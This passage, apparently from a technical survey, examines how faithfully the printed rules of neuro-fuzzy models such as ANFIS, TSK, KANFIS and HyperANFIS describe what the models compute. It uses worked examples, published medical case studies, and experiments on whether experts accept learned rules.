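The first part is the average of the rules' own slopes, which is +1 in rule base A. The second part comes from weight moving between the rules. Each extra milligram moves a tenth of the weight from the "low" rule to the "high" rule, whose prediction is always 15 lower, so this part is −1.5 and the total is −0.5. The prediction in A falls as the dose rises only because the weights change, and neither consequent shows this.

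There are infinitely many such rule bases. Write the two consequents as y = a₁x + b₁ for "low" and y = a₂x + b₂ for "high". The output is then

y = b₁ + (a₁ + (b₂ − b₁)/10) · x + ((a₂ − a₁)/10) · x².

For this to equal −0.5x at every dose, the constant must be 0, the coefficient of x must be −0.5 and the coefficient of x² must be 0. Therefore b₁ = 0, a₁ = a₂ and b₂ = −5 − 10a₁. These are three equations for four unknowns, so one number, a, remains free:

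- IF dose is low THEN y = ax.
- IF dose is high THEN y = ax − 5 − 10a.

Rule base A has a = 1 and rule base B has a = −0.5. If a were 100, the rules would show blood pressure rising steeply with the dose, but the model would still predict −0.5x.

Predictions alone therefore cannot identify the rules, and more data would not help. A and B would get the same score on a test that compares only outputs, even though only one of them describes a given program's calculation.

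The predictions do determine part of each rule. For any value of a, the "low" rule gives 0 at a dose of 0, and the "high" rule gives −5 at a dose of 10. An expert could safely interpret each rule's output at the dose where it has full membership, but not its slope.

In this example, requiring constant consequents would leave only a = 0. The rules would then be "IF dose is low THEN no change" and "IF dose is high THEN a fall of 5".

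Another common way to break ties is to choose the coefficients whose squares have the smallest sum. With the dose in milligrams, this gives a slope of about −0.49, close to the slope in rule base B. If the developer records the dose as a fraction of the maximum, the same procedure gives a slope equivalent to −0.17 per milligram, so the printed rules would depend on the units.

The exact tie depends on the straight-line membership functions. With bell-shaped curves, different coefficients normally give different predictions. But if the curves overlap a lot, the differences can be tiny, and noise in the data may determine which coefficients fit best. Johansen and Babuška, in *On Multi-Objective Identification of Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Model Parameters*, link uninterpretable rules to this kind of poor identifiability and to the choice of membership functions.

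### Training each rule on its own region

Standard training permits rule base A because it measures only the error of the final average. If y is the observed value and yᵢ the prediction of rule i, this global error is

V = average of (y − Σ wᵢyᵢ)².

A rule can be very wrong in its own region as long as the other rules compensate for it. Yen, Wang and Gillespie (1998) warned in *A global-local learning algorithm for identifying Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy models* that the parts of a TSK model may show "erratic local behavior" that is hard to interpret. Yen and Gillespie (1999) wrote in *Fuzzy Modeling with Local and Global Objectives* that minimizing total error may produce a model whose "individual rules are misleading".

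Their solution was to reward each rule for fitting the data in its own region as well. The local error of rule i compares its prediction with the data directly, and counts each data point in proportion to the rule's weight there:

Vᵢ = average of wᵢ · (y − yᵢ)².

Johansen and Babuška write the combined method as minimizing V + Σ βᵢVᵢ, where the developer chooses each βᵢ. A larger βᵢ puts more emphasis on local fit.

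In the drug example, this selects rule base B. If the data follow y = −0.5x, every member of the family has zero global error, but its local errors are proportional to (a + 0.5)² and so are zero only when a = −0.5. Choosing the better rules does not increase the global error here, because the true relationship is a straight line and both rules can match it.

The result is different when the data follow a curve, such as y = x²/10. The rules "IF dose is low THEN y = 0" and "IF dose is high THEN y = x" reproduce this curve exactly, since (x/10) · x = x²/10. But y = 0 describes low doses poorly, because the curve is already rising there. If the doses in the data are evenly spread, fitting each rule only to its own region gives y = 0.8x − 1 for "low" and y = 1.2x − 3 for "high". Both lines follow the curve reasonably well in their own regions, but their weighted average is too low by 1 at both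 ends and too high by 0.5 in the middle. Smoothly blending rules that fit well locally does not generally give the best overall fit.

Johansen and Babuška measured this cost on ten breathing cycles from a patient on a ventilator. Each of their model's four rules predicted airway pressure from the volume of air in the lungs and its rate of flow:

pressure = E × volume + R × flow + P₀.

E is the elastance, or stiffness, of the lungs, and R is the resistance to airflow. Doctors can use these numbers to assess a patient's lungs, and neither should be negative. The results depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the rules:

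| Fitting method | E in the first rule | E in the fourth rule | Error of the whole model (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global error only | −696.5 | 25.5 | 1.11 |
| Local errors only | 38.9 | 8.3 | 1.91 |
| Weighted sum of both | 33.9 | −2.6 | 1.69 |
| Local fit, then limited global tuning | 39.9 | 7.3 | 1.74 |

The most accurate model contains a rule in which pressure falls by almost 700 units for each extra litre of air. Local fitting replaced this with a plausible stiffness but increased the overall error by 73%. The weighted sum was a compromise that still left an impossible value in the fourth rule. The last method first fits the rules locally, then lets global training move each coefficient by at most a set amount, here 1. An earlier variation in Yen and Gillespie's *Global and local performance in fuzzy modeling* (1998) used the local fit to initialize a Kalman filter, an algorithm that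 revises its estimates as data arrive.

How much error local fitting adds also depends on where the regions lie. When Johansen and Babuška chose regions that corresponded to phases of breathing, local fitting increased the error by 6%, from 1.38 to 1.46. When they slightly moved and resized two of the four fuzzy sets, it increased the error by 44%. This supports Yen and Gillespie's other proposal, to choose membership functions that divide the inputs into regions that simple rules can fit.

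All these errors come from one patient's recorded breaths, so they measure how closely each method fitted those breaths, not how well it would predict new ones. Wu and colleagues note that ANFIS can easily overfit by learning noise in its training data. Some of the accuracy that local fitting gives up might therefore not have carried over to new data.

Zhou and Gan tried to reduce the conflict by adjusting an exponent in the membership functions during training. Increasing this exponent widens the range over which membership is close to 1 and shrinks the overlap with neighbouring sets. The weights then hardly change inside each region, so the second part of the slope formula is close to zero and the model's slope is almost the same as the rule's. In the limit, the fuzzy sets become ordinary intervals and one rule fires at a time, much as in a decision tree. The model also loses its smooth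 transitions, and Zhou and Gan warn that it may fit the data less well. They therefore add a term to the training objective to balance the two aims.

They tested this on ten noisy versions of an artificial signal. Their method's average error was 0.67, compared with 1.21 for a combined global and local method that put heavy weight on local fit. The comparison may favour their method, because the other one did not adjust its membership functions. They also tried merging similar fuzzy sets, a popular way to make the words in a rule base easier to tell apart. An index of how far the rules' predictions differ from the model's output near the centres of the rules' regions was 3.14 with merging and 0.14 with their method. So rules can have clearly distinct conditions and still have consequents that misrepresent what the model does.

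This limits what some recent designs can achieve. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) adds a third pass to ANFIS training, which moves the centres of neighbouring fuzzy sets towards a target separation. Khaled and colleagues trained 5,032 models on nine datasets and report that their design consistently reached the target while staying competitive in accuracy. The extra pass changes only the antecedents and does not check whether a consequent fits its own region. However, the consequents are constants, so they cannot have the misleading slopes of rule base A.

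### When one rule takes all the weight

With many inputs, a TSK model can have the opposite problem, where a single rule determines almost every prediction instead of several rules compensating for each other.

Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, traced this to the normalization step. Multiplying bell-shaped memberships is the same as adding their exponents, so the firing strength of rule r is exp(Zᵣ), where

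Zᵣ = −Σ (x_d − m_d)² / 2σ_d²,

with one term for each input d, and with m_d and σ_d as the centre and width of the rule's fuzzy set for that input. The normalized weight is exp(Zᵣ) / Σ exp(Z). This is the softmax function, which neural networks commonly use to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. Each additional input makes Z more negative, and the gaps between the rules tend to widen too. Softmax turns a difference between two scores into a ratio between their weights, so wide gaps leave one rule with nearly everything.

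Cui and colleagues illustrate this with three rules. The last two columns apply their remedies to the same scores, assuming 100 inputs:

| Rule | Z with few inputs | Weight | Z with many inputs | Weight | Weight with HTSK | Weight with LogTSK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.40 | −10 | almost 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.27 | −50 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.33 | −30 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 | 0.22 |

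A model can be hard to explain even when one rule determines its output. That rule's consequent describes the output almost exactly, but the input may barely satisfy its antecedent. With Z = −10, for example, the firing strength of rule 1 is about 0.00005, and the rule dominates only because the others fit even worse. The same thing happened with the 20-year-old patient in the hospital model.

A different rule could also win for each input, in which case the whole rule base would still be useful. To check whether this happens, Cui and colleagues trained models with 60 rules on Amazon book reviews, using 400 features, and averaged each rule's weight over the data. A few rules had high averages, while most barely contributed. If an expert reviewed all 60 rules and approved 50, the approval rate would be a poor guide to the predictions, since the few important rules could be among the other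 ten.

The simplest remedy is to start training with wider membership functions. HTSK, which Cui and colleagues proposed, replaces the sum in Z with an average over the inputs, which has the same effect as multiplying every width by the square root of the number of inputs. LogTSK, an earlier method by other researchers, makes each weight proportional to 1/|Z|, so multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the weights. Cui and colleagues compared TSK methods on 14 datasets with 10 to 4,955 features. HTSK and LogTSK had similar average accuracy, and both did better than the other methods.

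With these remedies, the model's output is again an average that is difficult to explain. In HTSK, nearly every rule fires on every input, even in a model with 200 rules. Wu and colleagues point out that a fuzzy system becomes harder to interpret when each input activates too many rules.

HTSK also changes what AND means. In an ordinary TSK rule, one membership of 0.01 makes the firing strength 0.01 or less, however well the other conditions hold. HTSK instead takes the geometric mean of the memberships. If a rule has 100 conditions, 99 with a membership of 1 and one with a membership of 0.01, its firing strength is 0.01^(1/100), or about 0.95. The condition that almost fails barely lowers the firing strength, although the printed rule still joins it to the others with AND.

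### Rules that add their conditions

A complete rule base also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With three fuzzy sets per input, it needs 3 rules for one input, 9 for two and 59,049 for ten. *KANFIS* (Yong, Pei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by adding the memberships in each rule instead of multiplying them. The output is a weighted sum of the rules, without normalization. The number of parameters then grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

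Two terms in the training objective keep the rules short and different from each other. One pushes the model to use a feature fully in a rule or drop it, and the other penalizes rules that fire on the same inputs. On a dataset of spam emails, this kind of regularization reduced the number of features per rule by 64%. A version of KANFIS classified 93.9% of the emails correctly, compared with 88.3% for an ANFIS that used clustering to limit its rules. The ordinary ANFIS could not handle so many features.

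The printed rules still use AND, and here it means something quite different. One rule from a model of a power plant's output is "IF exhaust vacuum is low AND humidity is low". Its contribution to the output is

0.2038 × (2.31 × low vacuum + 1.61 × low humidity).

When both conditions hold fully, the rule adds 0.80. When the vacuum is fully low and the humidity is not low at all, the rule still adds 0.47, which is 59% of its maximum. An ordinary ANFIS rule would have a firing strength of zero in the second case.

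Because everything in a one-layer KANFIS is a sum, its terms can be regrouped. Another of the printed rules is "IF ambient temperature is medium AND ambient pressure is high". After multiplying out the weights, the two rules contribute:

- 0.47 × low vacuum + 0.33 × low humidity.
- 0.86 × medium temperature + 0.12 × high pressure.

Swapping the second terms gives two different rules, "IF vacuum is low AND pressure is high" and "IF temperature is medium AND humidity is low", but the total stays the same for every input. As in the drug example, different rules can give the same predictions, so the extra training terms and the course of training determine which conditions appear together. An engineer who approved the combination of low vacuum and low humidity would be approving a grouping that does not affect the predictions.

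A one-layer KANFIS is therefore a sum of separate curves, one for each input, and plotting those curves would describe it more directly than the rules do. Such a sum cannot represent a true AND, which outputs 1 when two conditions both hold and 0 otherwise, because f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) equals 0 for any sum of one-variable functions but 1 for AND. This contradicts an appendix to *KANFIS*, which presents a proof that the one-layer network can approximate any continuous function. Networks with more layers can represent interactions, but their later rules take the outputs of earlier rules as inputs instead of named measurements.

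Yong and colleagues checked their rules against the scientific literature and concluded that the model had rediscovered physical and physiological laws, but one rule in their medical model gives reason for caution. For "IF age is high", the printed contribution to the high-risk score is −0.3013 × (2.81 × high age), which is negative. Yet the accompanying medical claim, which is supposed to support the rule, is that advanced age increases cardiovascular risk. The two might be compatible if high age lowered the scores for low and medium risk even more, but the table does not give those formulas for this rule.

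### What "transparent" adds

Some models not marketed as transparent perform the same calculation as a TSK model. Wu and colleagues call two models functionally equivalent if both can implement exactly the same function with relatively few parameters. This is stricter than requiring that both can approximate the same functions when their size is unlimited.

One equivalent design is the mixture of experts. It consists of several small models, the "experts", and a gating network that decides how much weight each expert gets for a given input. Wu and colleagues show that a TSK model is identical to a mixture of experts under these conditions:

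- The TSK model uses bell-shaped membership functions and multiplies them.
- The gating network applies softmax to the same scores Z that give the rules' firing strengths.
- Each expert uses the same formula as the consequent of the corresponding rule.

When a neuro-fuzzy model is viewed as a mixture of experts, the rules' antecedents are the gating network and their consequents are the experts. The experts in a mixture can also be large neural networks, in which case a reader can learn very little from the design about what the model computes.

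The other equivalent design is the radial basis function network, a neural network whose units respond most strongly to inputs near a particular point. It is equivalent to a TSK model that has one rule per unit if each rule has a constant consequent and multiplies bell-curve memberships of the same width, and if both models combine their results in the same way. One could print each unit as "IF the input is near this point THEN the output is 5" without changing the network.

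So the word "transparent" does not pick out a special kind of function or calculation. It also does not guarantee that the individual parts make sense. In fact, the original way of training a mixture of experts can do better on this point than standard ANFIS training. As Wu and colleagues give it, the error is the sum of

wₖ · (y − yₖ)²

over all experts and data points. Apart from averaging, this is the same as the local errors that Yen and colleagues added to TSK training. It rewards each expert for being right on the inputs where it has the most weight. A neural-network design can therefore have parts that are more meaningful on their own than the rules of a model that people call transparent. Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that when developers build TSK models purely for performance, the reasoning becomes about as opaque as that of a black box.

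A model is easier to understand when it has few rules, its inputs are familiar measurements, and each rule's consequent fits its own region. The two-rule hospital model meets the first two conditions, and we could check the third by comparing each consequent with data from the patients it mostly covers. A mixture of two linear experts could meet all three just as well.

The remaining difference is that the hospital's rules use words like "old" and "high", which let a cardiologist read them without studying the curves behind them. But the calculation uses only the curves' centres and widths, so if someone replaced "old" with "young" in the printout, the model would still calculate the patient's risk as 17.3%.

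## How learned parameters are turned into words

In *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, Alonso, Castiello and Mencar divide a fuzzy model into two layers. The lower layer contains the membership functions and the operations that combine them, and it determines every output. The upper layer contains the rules and words that people read, so renaming a fuzzy set from "old" to "young" leaves the prediction unchanged. Alonso and colleagues write that the link between a word and a fuzzy set is in principle arbitrary, as long as the same word always stands for the same set.

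When experts wrote the rules, developers started with an expert's words and drew curves to match. In a system that learns from data, the algorithm produces the curves first, and a person or program then has to find words for them.

### From a fuzzy set to a printed rule

Turning trained numbers into readable rules can take five steps: naming, rounding, merging similar sets, dropping conditions and dropping rules. Developers can apply the last four to the model itself, which changes its predictions, or only to the printout, which then no longer describes the model exactly.

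The simplest way to name fuzzy sets is to sort them by their centres and assign them words in that order, from "low" to "high". This keeps the order but discards the positions and widths. A word can also suggest a shape that the curve doesn't have. In the two-rule stroke model, the curve for "old" peaks at 80, so a 100-year-old is old only to degree 0.14, compared with 0.61 for a 70-year-old. "Around 80" would be a more accurate name.

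Rounding a coefficient causes an error that grows with the input. If the learned coefficient for age is 0.2437 and the printout gives 0.2, the printed formula's result is 3.1 percentage points too low for a 70-year-old. Printing only the predicted class is a coarser kind of rounding, because a rule that gives a 52% probability of disease and one that gives 98% can both end in "THEN disease".

Merging replaces two similar sets with one. Suppose one rule predicts a risk of 8% for ages around 58, another predicts 14% for ages around 64, and both sets have a width of 5. Blending the two predictions gives about 10% for a 58-year-old and 12% for a 64-year-old. If the developer merges the sets into "around 61", both rules fire equally for everyone and both patients get 11%.

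Riid and Preden's *Interpretability improvement of fuzzy rule-based classifiers via rule compression* presents three algorithms for dropping conditions from individual rules. Dropping a condition is harmless only when it is redundant. In the stroke model, a 70-year-old with a systolic pressure of 100 has a predicted risk of 5.1%, because the rule for old patients with high pressure barely fires. Deleting "pressure is high" from that rule raises the prediction to 14.6%.

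Dropping a whole rule redistributes its weight among the remaining rules. Without the rule for middle-aged patients, the 20-year-old with a pressure of 90 gets a risk of 5% instead of 1.5%, and that 5% comes from a rule about people who are old and have high blood pressure.

### Constraints on the fuzzy sets

Researchers try to keep the words meaningful by restricting which fuzzy sets a model may use. Alonso and colleagues list the usual constraints, including these:

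- **Distinguishability:** the sets for an input are far enough apart to deserve different words.
- **Coverage:** every possible value belongs to at least one set to a minimum degree, often 0.5.
- **Ordering:** "low" comes before "medium", and "medium" before "high".
- **Number:** each input has at most nine sets, and usually three to five, so that people can remember them.
- **Normality:** at least one value belongs fully to each set.
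- **Convexity:** a value between two others belongs to the set at least as much as the less typical of the two.

Making fuzzy sets more distinguishable can reduce coverage, because moving them apart can leave gaps between them. A common compromise is to let neighbouring sets cross where both memberships are 0.5. *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) also lists complementarity, which requires each value's memberships in the different sets to add up to about 1.

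These constraints concern how the sets relate to each other and to the range of the data, not what a reader means by the words. If a clinic's patients are all between 65 and 95, a model with "young" at 65, "middle" at 80 and "old" at 95 can meet every constraint, but a doctor who reads "IF the patient is young" will think of someone younger than 65.

A few criteria refer to something outside the model. One requires certain sets to peak at values with a special meaning, such as the freezing point of water or normal body temperature. Gacto and colleagues developed an index that measures how far the sets moved during tuning, how much their shape changed and how much area they still share with the original sets. A good score means that tuning changed the sets little. If a doctor, rather than an algorithm, drew the original sets, it is also evidence that the words still mean roughly what the doctor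 intended.

### Training for accuracy and separation in turn

The extra pass that Khaled and colleagues added to ANFIS training alternates with the passes that improve accuracy. It holds the widths fixed and moves only the centres, towards a target separation between neighbouring sets. For sets with centres c₁ and c₂ and widths s₁ and s₂, the separation is

D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²).

The inputs run from 0 to 1, and the target is between 0.4 and 0.5. Training stops when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves, whether or not the sets have reached the target.

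In the main comparison, which used five rules per model, the average separation was 0.50 on all nine datasets, compared with 0.08 to 0.16 for ordinary ANFIS. The loss of accuracy was usually small. R², the share of variation a model accounts for, fell from 0.94 to 0.92 on power plant data and rose from 0.95 to 0.98 on daily bicycle rentals. The worst case was aircraft noise, where it fell from 0.56 to 0.43. Combining both aims in one weighted sum worked much less well. On the power plant data, separation exceeded 0.25 with that method only when R² dropped below 0.8.

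Sets with a separation of 0.50 can be less than half the range apart, because D also counts differences in width. With five rules, each input has five sets and four gaps between neighbouring centres. Khaled and colleagues keep the centres between 0 and 1, so the gaps average at most 0.25. For D to average 0.50, the widths of neighbouring sets must also differ by at least 0.25 on average. Two sets that peak at the same centre, with widths of 0.1 and 0.6, would score exactly 0.50. They would be hard to label with two different words, except perhaps "medium" and "roughly medium".

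The experiments did not involve readers, so "explainable" here refers to a distance between parameters. By contrast, *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues, 2025) includes a user study. It tested whether the criteria from the literature that their tool, FuzzIC, uses to score a rule base matter in practice. Some criteria captured characteristics that made rules significantly more interpretable, while others had less influence than expected. Answers to an earlier web poll, reported in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009), varied so much that they led to a call for indices that adapt to the problem and the user.

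Such studies can help developers decide which constraints are worth some loss of accuracy, but they do not test whether a reader who finds the rules clear has understood the model correctly.

### Six rules for preeclampsia

Salinas, Velandia and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Fuzzy Framework for Assessing Preeclampsia Classification*, built a model to detect preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. They combined data on 574 women, 72 of whom had it. A fuzzy decision tree produced 76 rules, or 82 according to another passage in the paper. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best, then selected six. MAP is mean arterial pressure and BMI is body mass index:

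| Rule | Conditions | Printed conclusion | Probability of preeclampsia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAP very low AND BMI high | No preeclampsia | 16.4% |
| 2 | MAP low AND BMI low | No preeclampsia | 0% |
| 3 | MAP low | No preeclampsia | 0.07% |
| 4 | MAP high | Preeclampsia | 52.0% |
| 5 | MAP high AND BMI very low AND age low | No preeclampsia | 20.8% |
| 6 | MAP high AND BMI medium AND age low | Preeclampsia | 66.4% |

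Salinas and colleagues call rule 4 intuitive and clinically plausible. Few doctors would disagree, since high blood pressure is part of the definition of preeclampsia. But the rule's conclusion, "preeclampsia", has a probability of only 0.52, against 0.48 for no preeclampsia. The rule is informative, because 12.5% of the women in the data had the condition and 0.52 is about four times that, but its conclusion is still close to even odds. The researchers print these probabilities, but a doctor who saw only the IF-THEN sentence would be approving a much firmer claim.

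Rule 4 may also have lost some conditions. In a decision tree, "MAP is high" cannot be a complete path if rules 5 and 6 continue from the same condition. If the probabilities were calculated before any conditions were dropped, they apply to a narrower group of women than the printed rule does.

The fuzzy sets satisfy the usual constraints, with four triangular sets per input, in the right order, whose memberships add up to 1. Yet "medium" BMI peaks at 30.3, just above the usual threshold for obesity. A blood pressure of 140/90, the usual threshold for hypertension in pregnancy, corresponds to a MAP of about 107, which is "high" to degree 0.17 and "medium" to degree 0.83. Even 113, the average MAP of women with preeclampsia in this dataset, is more "medium" than "high".

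No rule mentions medium pressure. "Low" ends at a MAP of 101, where "high" begins, so only the three rules for high pressure can fire between 101 and 133. If the classifier acts on any rule that fires, however weakly, "IF MAP is high" effectively means "IF MAP is above 101", or a blood pressure above about 130/87. A doctor would have to combine the fuzzy sets with the list of rules to work this out.

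No rule fired for ten of the 199 women in a separate validation set. Salinas and colleagues describe this as caution by the model but acknowledge that it is a gap in the rules. The published counts of right and wrong predictions suggest the gap is serious. They include 85 women with preeclampsia for each of the two comparison models but only 76 for the fuzzy model, so nine of the ten unclassified women had the condition. The fuzzy model found 73 of the 85 women with preeclampsia, or 86%. The reported figure of 96% leaves out the women it did not classify.

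The printed sets may explain this. The "high" triangle ends at its peak of 133.3, so if the software follows it literally, it does not count a woman with a MAP of 140 as having high blood pressure to any degree.

The researchers report no study with clinicians, so the evidence for plausibility is their own judgement. Cutting the 76 rules to six does not by itself reduce faithfulness, because the classifier runs those six. But the list doesn't show how the model resolves conflicts, such as between rules 4 and 5, which can fire for the same woman and reach opposite conclusions. The researchers also translated the fuzzy sets into a second program to explain individual cases. That program's explanations would be faithful only if it reproduced the classifier's outputs.

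The rules may not hold elsewhere, because "age is low" may partly indicate which study a woman came from. The data combined a British group with an average age of 33, in which 7 of 438 women had preeclampsia, with younger groups from India and Thailand, in which 65 of 134 did.

### Simplifying rules by the logic of their words

Readers also draw conclusions from how rules fit together. Consider a classifier with these three rules:

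- IF age is young AND pressure is high THEN high risk.
- IF age is old AND pressure is high THEN high risk.
- IF pressure is normal THEN low risk.

If "young" and "old" are the only words for age, a reader will naturally conclude that high pressure means high risk at any age. Whether the model predicts high risk at every age depends on its fuzzy sets and how it combines the rules.

Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2009), in *A Logic-Based Approach for Evaluating Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers*, turned this into a test with four steps:

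1. Treat each rule as a row in a truth table, as if its conditions were simply true or false.
2. Shorten the table with a variant of the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas.
3. Turn the shortened table back into fuzzy rules.
4. Compare how accurately the original and simplified rules classify the data.

If the accuracy is similar, the labels behave roughly as logic says they should, but if it differs a lot, they may not be meaningful. This comparison tests cointension, the agreement between what the labels mean to a reader and what the fuzzy sets do in the model.

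In the example, the second step merges the first two rules into "IF pressure is high THEN high risk". Suppose all the sets are bell curves, with "young" centred at 30 and "old" at 80, both with a width of 10, and "high" centred at 160 and "normal" at 120, both with a width of 20. The rule that fires most strongly decides the class. For a 55-year-old with a pressure of 150, the first two rules each fire at 0.04 and the third at 0.32, so the original model predicts low risk. In the simplified model, the merged rule fires at 0.88, which changes the prediction to high risk.

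This model fails because its age sets leave a gap in the middle, but closing the gap is not enough to make the original and merged models agree. Suppose the developer replaces the age curves with straight lines that meet the coverage constraint, so that a 55-year-old is young and old to degree 0.5 each. At a pressure of 145, the first two rules fire at 0.38 each and the third at 0.46, so the original model predicts low risk. The merged rule fires at 0.75 and predicts high risk.

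If the model instead adds the strengths of all rules for the same class, the first two rules total 0.75 and the models agree. They agree for every patient, because the two age memberships always add up to 1. The same words and fuzzy sets can therefore pass or fail depending on how the model combines its rules. Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar (2011) also take the whole inference procedure into account in *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*. They applied their assessment to classifiers that predict the course of a kidney disease, all of which were highly interpretable by structural measures.

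Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, tested existing classifiers that various learning methods had derived from a well-known benchmark dataset. Some failed the test even though their structure counted as interpretable. Structural measures cover features such as the number of rules and the arrangement of the fuzzy sets, so a model can score well on them and still mislead anyone who reasons from the words in its rules. In *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (2011), however, the same group designed classifiers that combined semantic interpretability with good accuracy.

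Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The simplification treats words as symbols, so swapping "young" and "old" throughout would not affect the result. Mencar and colleagues test only a word's logical properties because a reader's full understanding of it is hard to write down. Comparing accuracy can also hide disagreements. Two models that each classify 90 of 100 patients correctly could disagree about as many as 20 of them, so a patient-by-patient comparison would be stricter.

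A classifier that fails may still have a faithful printout, meaning the software runs exactly the rules and fuzzy sets shown, but what the reader infers from the words is wrong.

### Printed conditions that the model does not check separately

In *HyperANFIS* (Pei, Su and colleagues, August 2026), the gap between printout and computation is wider. The model works in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows much faster with distance than in ordinary space. Pei and colleagues trained it on 569 samples of breast tissue, each with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. One of its twelve rules appears in print as:

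IF mean radius is LOW AND mean concavity is LOW AND mean concave points is LOW AND worst radius is LOW THEN benign.

An ordinary ANFIS rule would calculate a membership for each of these conditions and multiply them. HyperANFIS has no fuzzy set for "low radius". It calculates a single distance d between the sample and the rule's centre, using all 30 measurements, and the rule's membership is

μ = exp(−d² / (2 · 30 · σ²)),

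where σ is the rule's width. The word "LOW" describes where the centre lies on one measurement. Pei and colleagues state that this centre is not the rule's boundary. They print three or four measurements per rule for readability, and say that the others remain part of the full condition.

The omitted measurements can outweigh the printed ones. This is easier to calculate in the paper's version of the model that uses ordinary flat space. There, a rule might have σ = 1 and four printed measurements. If a sample matches the centre exactly on those four but is 2 units away on each of the other 26, d² = 104 and the membership is 0.18. If another sample is 2 units away on each of the four printed measurements and matches on the rest, d² = 16 and the membership is 0.77. The rule fires four times as strongly for the second sample, even though it fits the printout worse. Real samples would rarely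 be this extreme, because measurements such as radius and area rise and fall together, but the printout doesn't show how much the omitted measurements matter.

The prediction also depends on more than one rule. Pei and colleagues calculate an effective number of active rules, which is 1 when a single rule has all the weight and higher when several share it. In a comparison that used one random seed, the average was 6.67 for HyperANFIS and 1.14 for ordinary ANFIS. They consider the higher number an improvement because fuzzy reasoning is supposed to combine evidence gradually. Alonso and colleagues instead recommend that as few rules as possible fire at once, so that people can follow each rule's contribution.

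The paper prints the six rules that most often have the largest weight. The rule above has the largest weight for 21.1% of validation samples, but it could still have well under half the weight for those samples, because nearly seven rules effectively share each prediction.

Pei and colleagues support the rules by citing medical studies of cell nuclei, which report, for example, that nuclei in benign tissue tend to be smaller and have fewer concave points than those in malignant tissue. These studies are evidence that the printed patterns are plausible and that some of them hold outside the dataset. But this evidence is not very demanding, because the researchers could have cited support for a benign rule whether it included low or high variation. One benign rule includes low variation in nuclear size, and for this they cite a study that found greater variation in malignant samples. Another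 includes high variation in radius, and for this they cite a study showing that variation also occurs in benign disease.

Accuracy does not show whether the printed rules are faithful to the full model either. HyperANFIS classified 98.5% of the samples correctly, compared with 91.5% for ordinary ANFIS, but it used all 30 measurements and all twelve rules. A better check would be to build a classifier from only the printed rules and conditions, then compare its outputs with the full model's for each sample.

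## Which rules experts accept, and why

Experts tend to prefer rules that agree with what they already know about their field. Experiments with learned rules have found other influences, such as the number of conditions in a rule and the percentage printed beside it. None of these depends on whether the rule describes what the model computes.

### Two neurologists and 32 rule lists

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, used a rule learner called FOCL to screen patients for early dementia. The data included each patient's age, years of education and answers to two short tests of memory and orientation. Doctors normally add up the errors on such a test and compare the total with a threshold. FOCL learned ordered rule lists instead, including this one:

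1. IF over 5 years of education AND does not know the date AND does not know the name of a nearby street THEN normal.
2. ELSE IF needed more than 2 repetitions to recite an address correctly AND aged over 86 THEN normal.
3. ELSE IF over 9 years of education AND fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address later THEN normal.
4. ELSE impaired.

The first two lines treat wrong answers and old age as signs of health. On average, 2.13 of the 4.65 conditions in a list contradicted medical expectations in this way. Pazzani and colleagues suggest two reasons. FOCL chooses the later conditions in a rule using only the patients who meet the earlier ones, and coincidences are more likely in such small groups. Several conditions may also separate the patients about equally well, and FOCL may then happen to pick one that makes no medical sense.

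The researchers then added monotonicity constraints, so that more errors, for instance, could count only towards "impaired". Accuracy on new patients was almost the same with the constraints (90.7%) as without them (90.6%). When they reversed every constraint, so that old age could count only as a sign of health, FOCL's accuracy was still 88.1%. Some of that accuracy may come from the default line, but medically backward rules evidently lowered accuracy only slightly on these data.

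Two neurologists each received 32 lists on separate sheets of paper, in random order. FOCL had learned half of them with the constraints and half without. The neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients:

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of lists learned without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating of lists learned with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
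| Strength of correlation between rating and number of violations | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Both neurologists preferred the constrained lists. Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules, but Neurologist 2 had no connection with the project and did not know its aim. However, an average of 2.38 out of 10 is far from acceptance, and two people are a very small sample.

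The same researchers extended the comparison in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), which used one dataset on dementia and another on the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing, on average, to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) used a survey of clinicians to choose constraints for a prostate cancer model.

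In the 1997 study, every sheet showed a complete model, so anyone who followed a list by hand would have reached the same answer as the software. All 32 lists were therefore equally faithful, and differences in faithfulness cannot explain why the neurologists' average ratings ranged from 0.25 to 5.56.

### What makes one rule more convincing than another

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran a larger series of experiments with members of the public. They recruited 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada through a crowdsourcing platform and collected 2,958 judgements. Participants saw two learned rules at a time and said which was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The rules predicted traffic deaths by country, the quality of living in cities, film ratings and whether mushrooms were poisonous. The researchers chose these topics because most people could understand the rules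 without knowing whether they were true.
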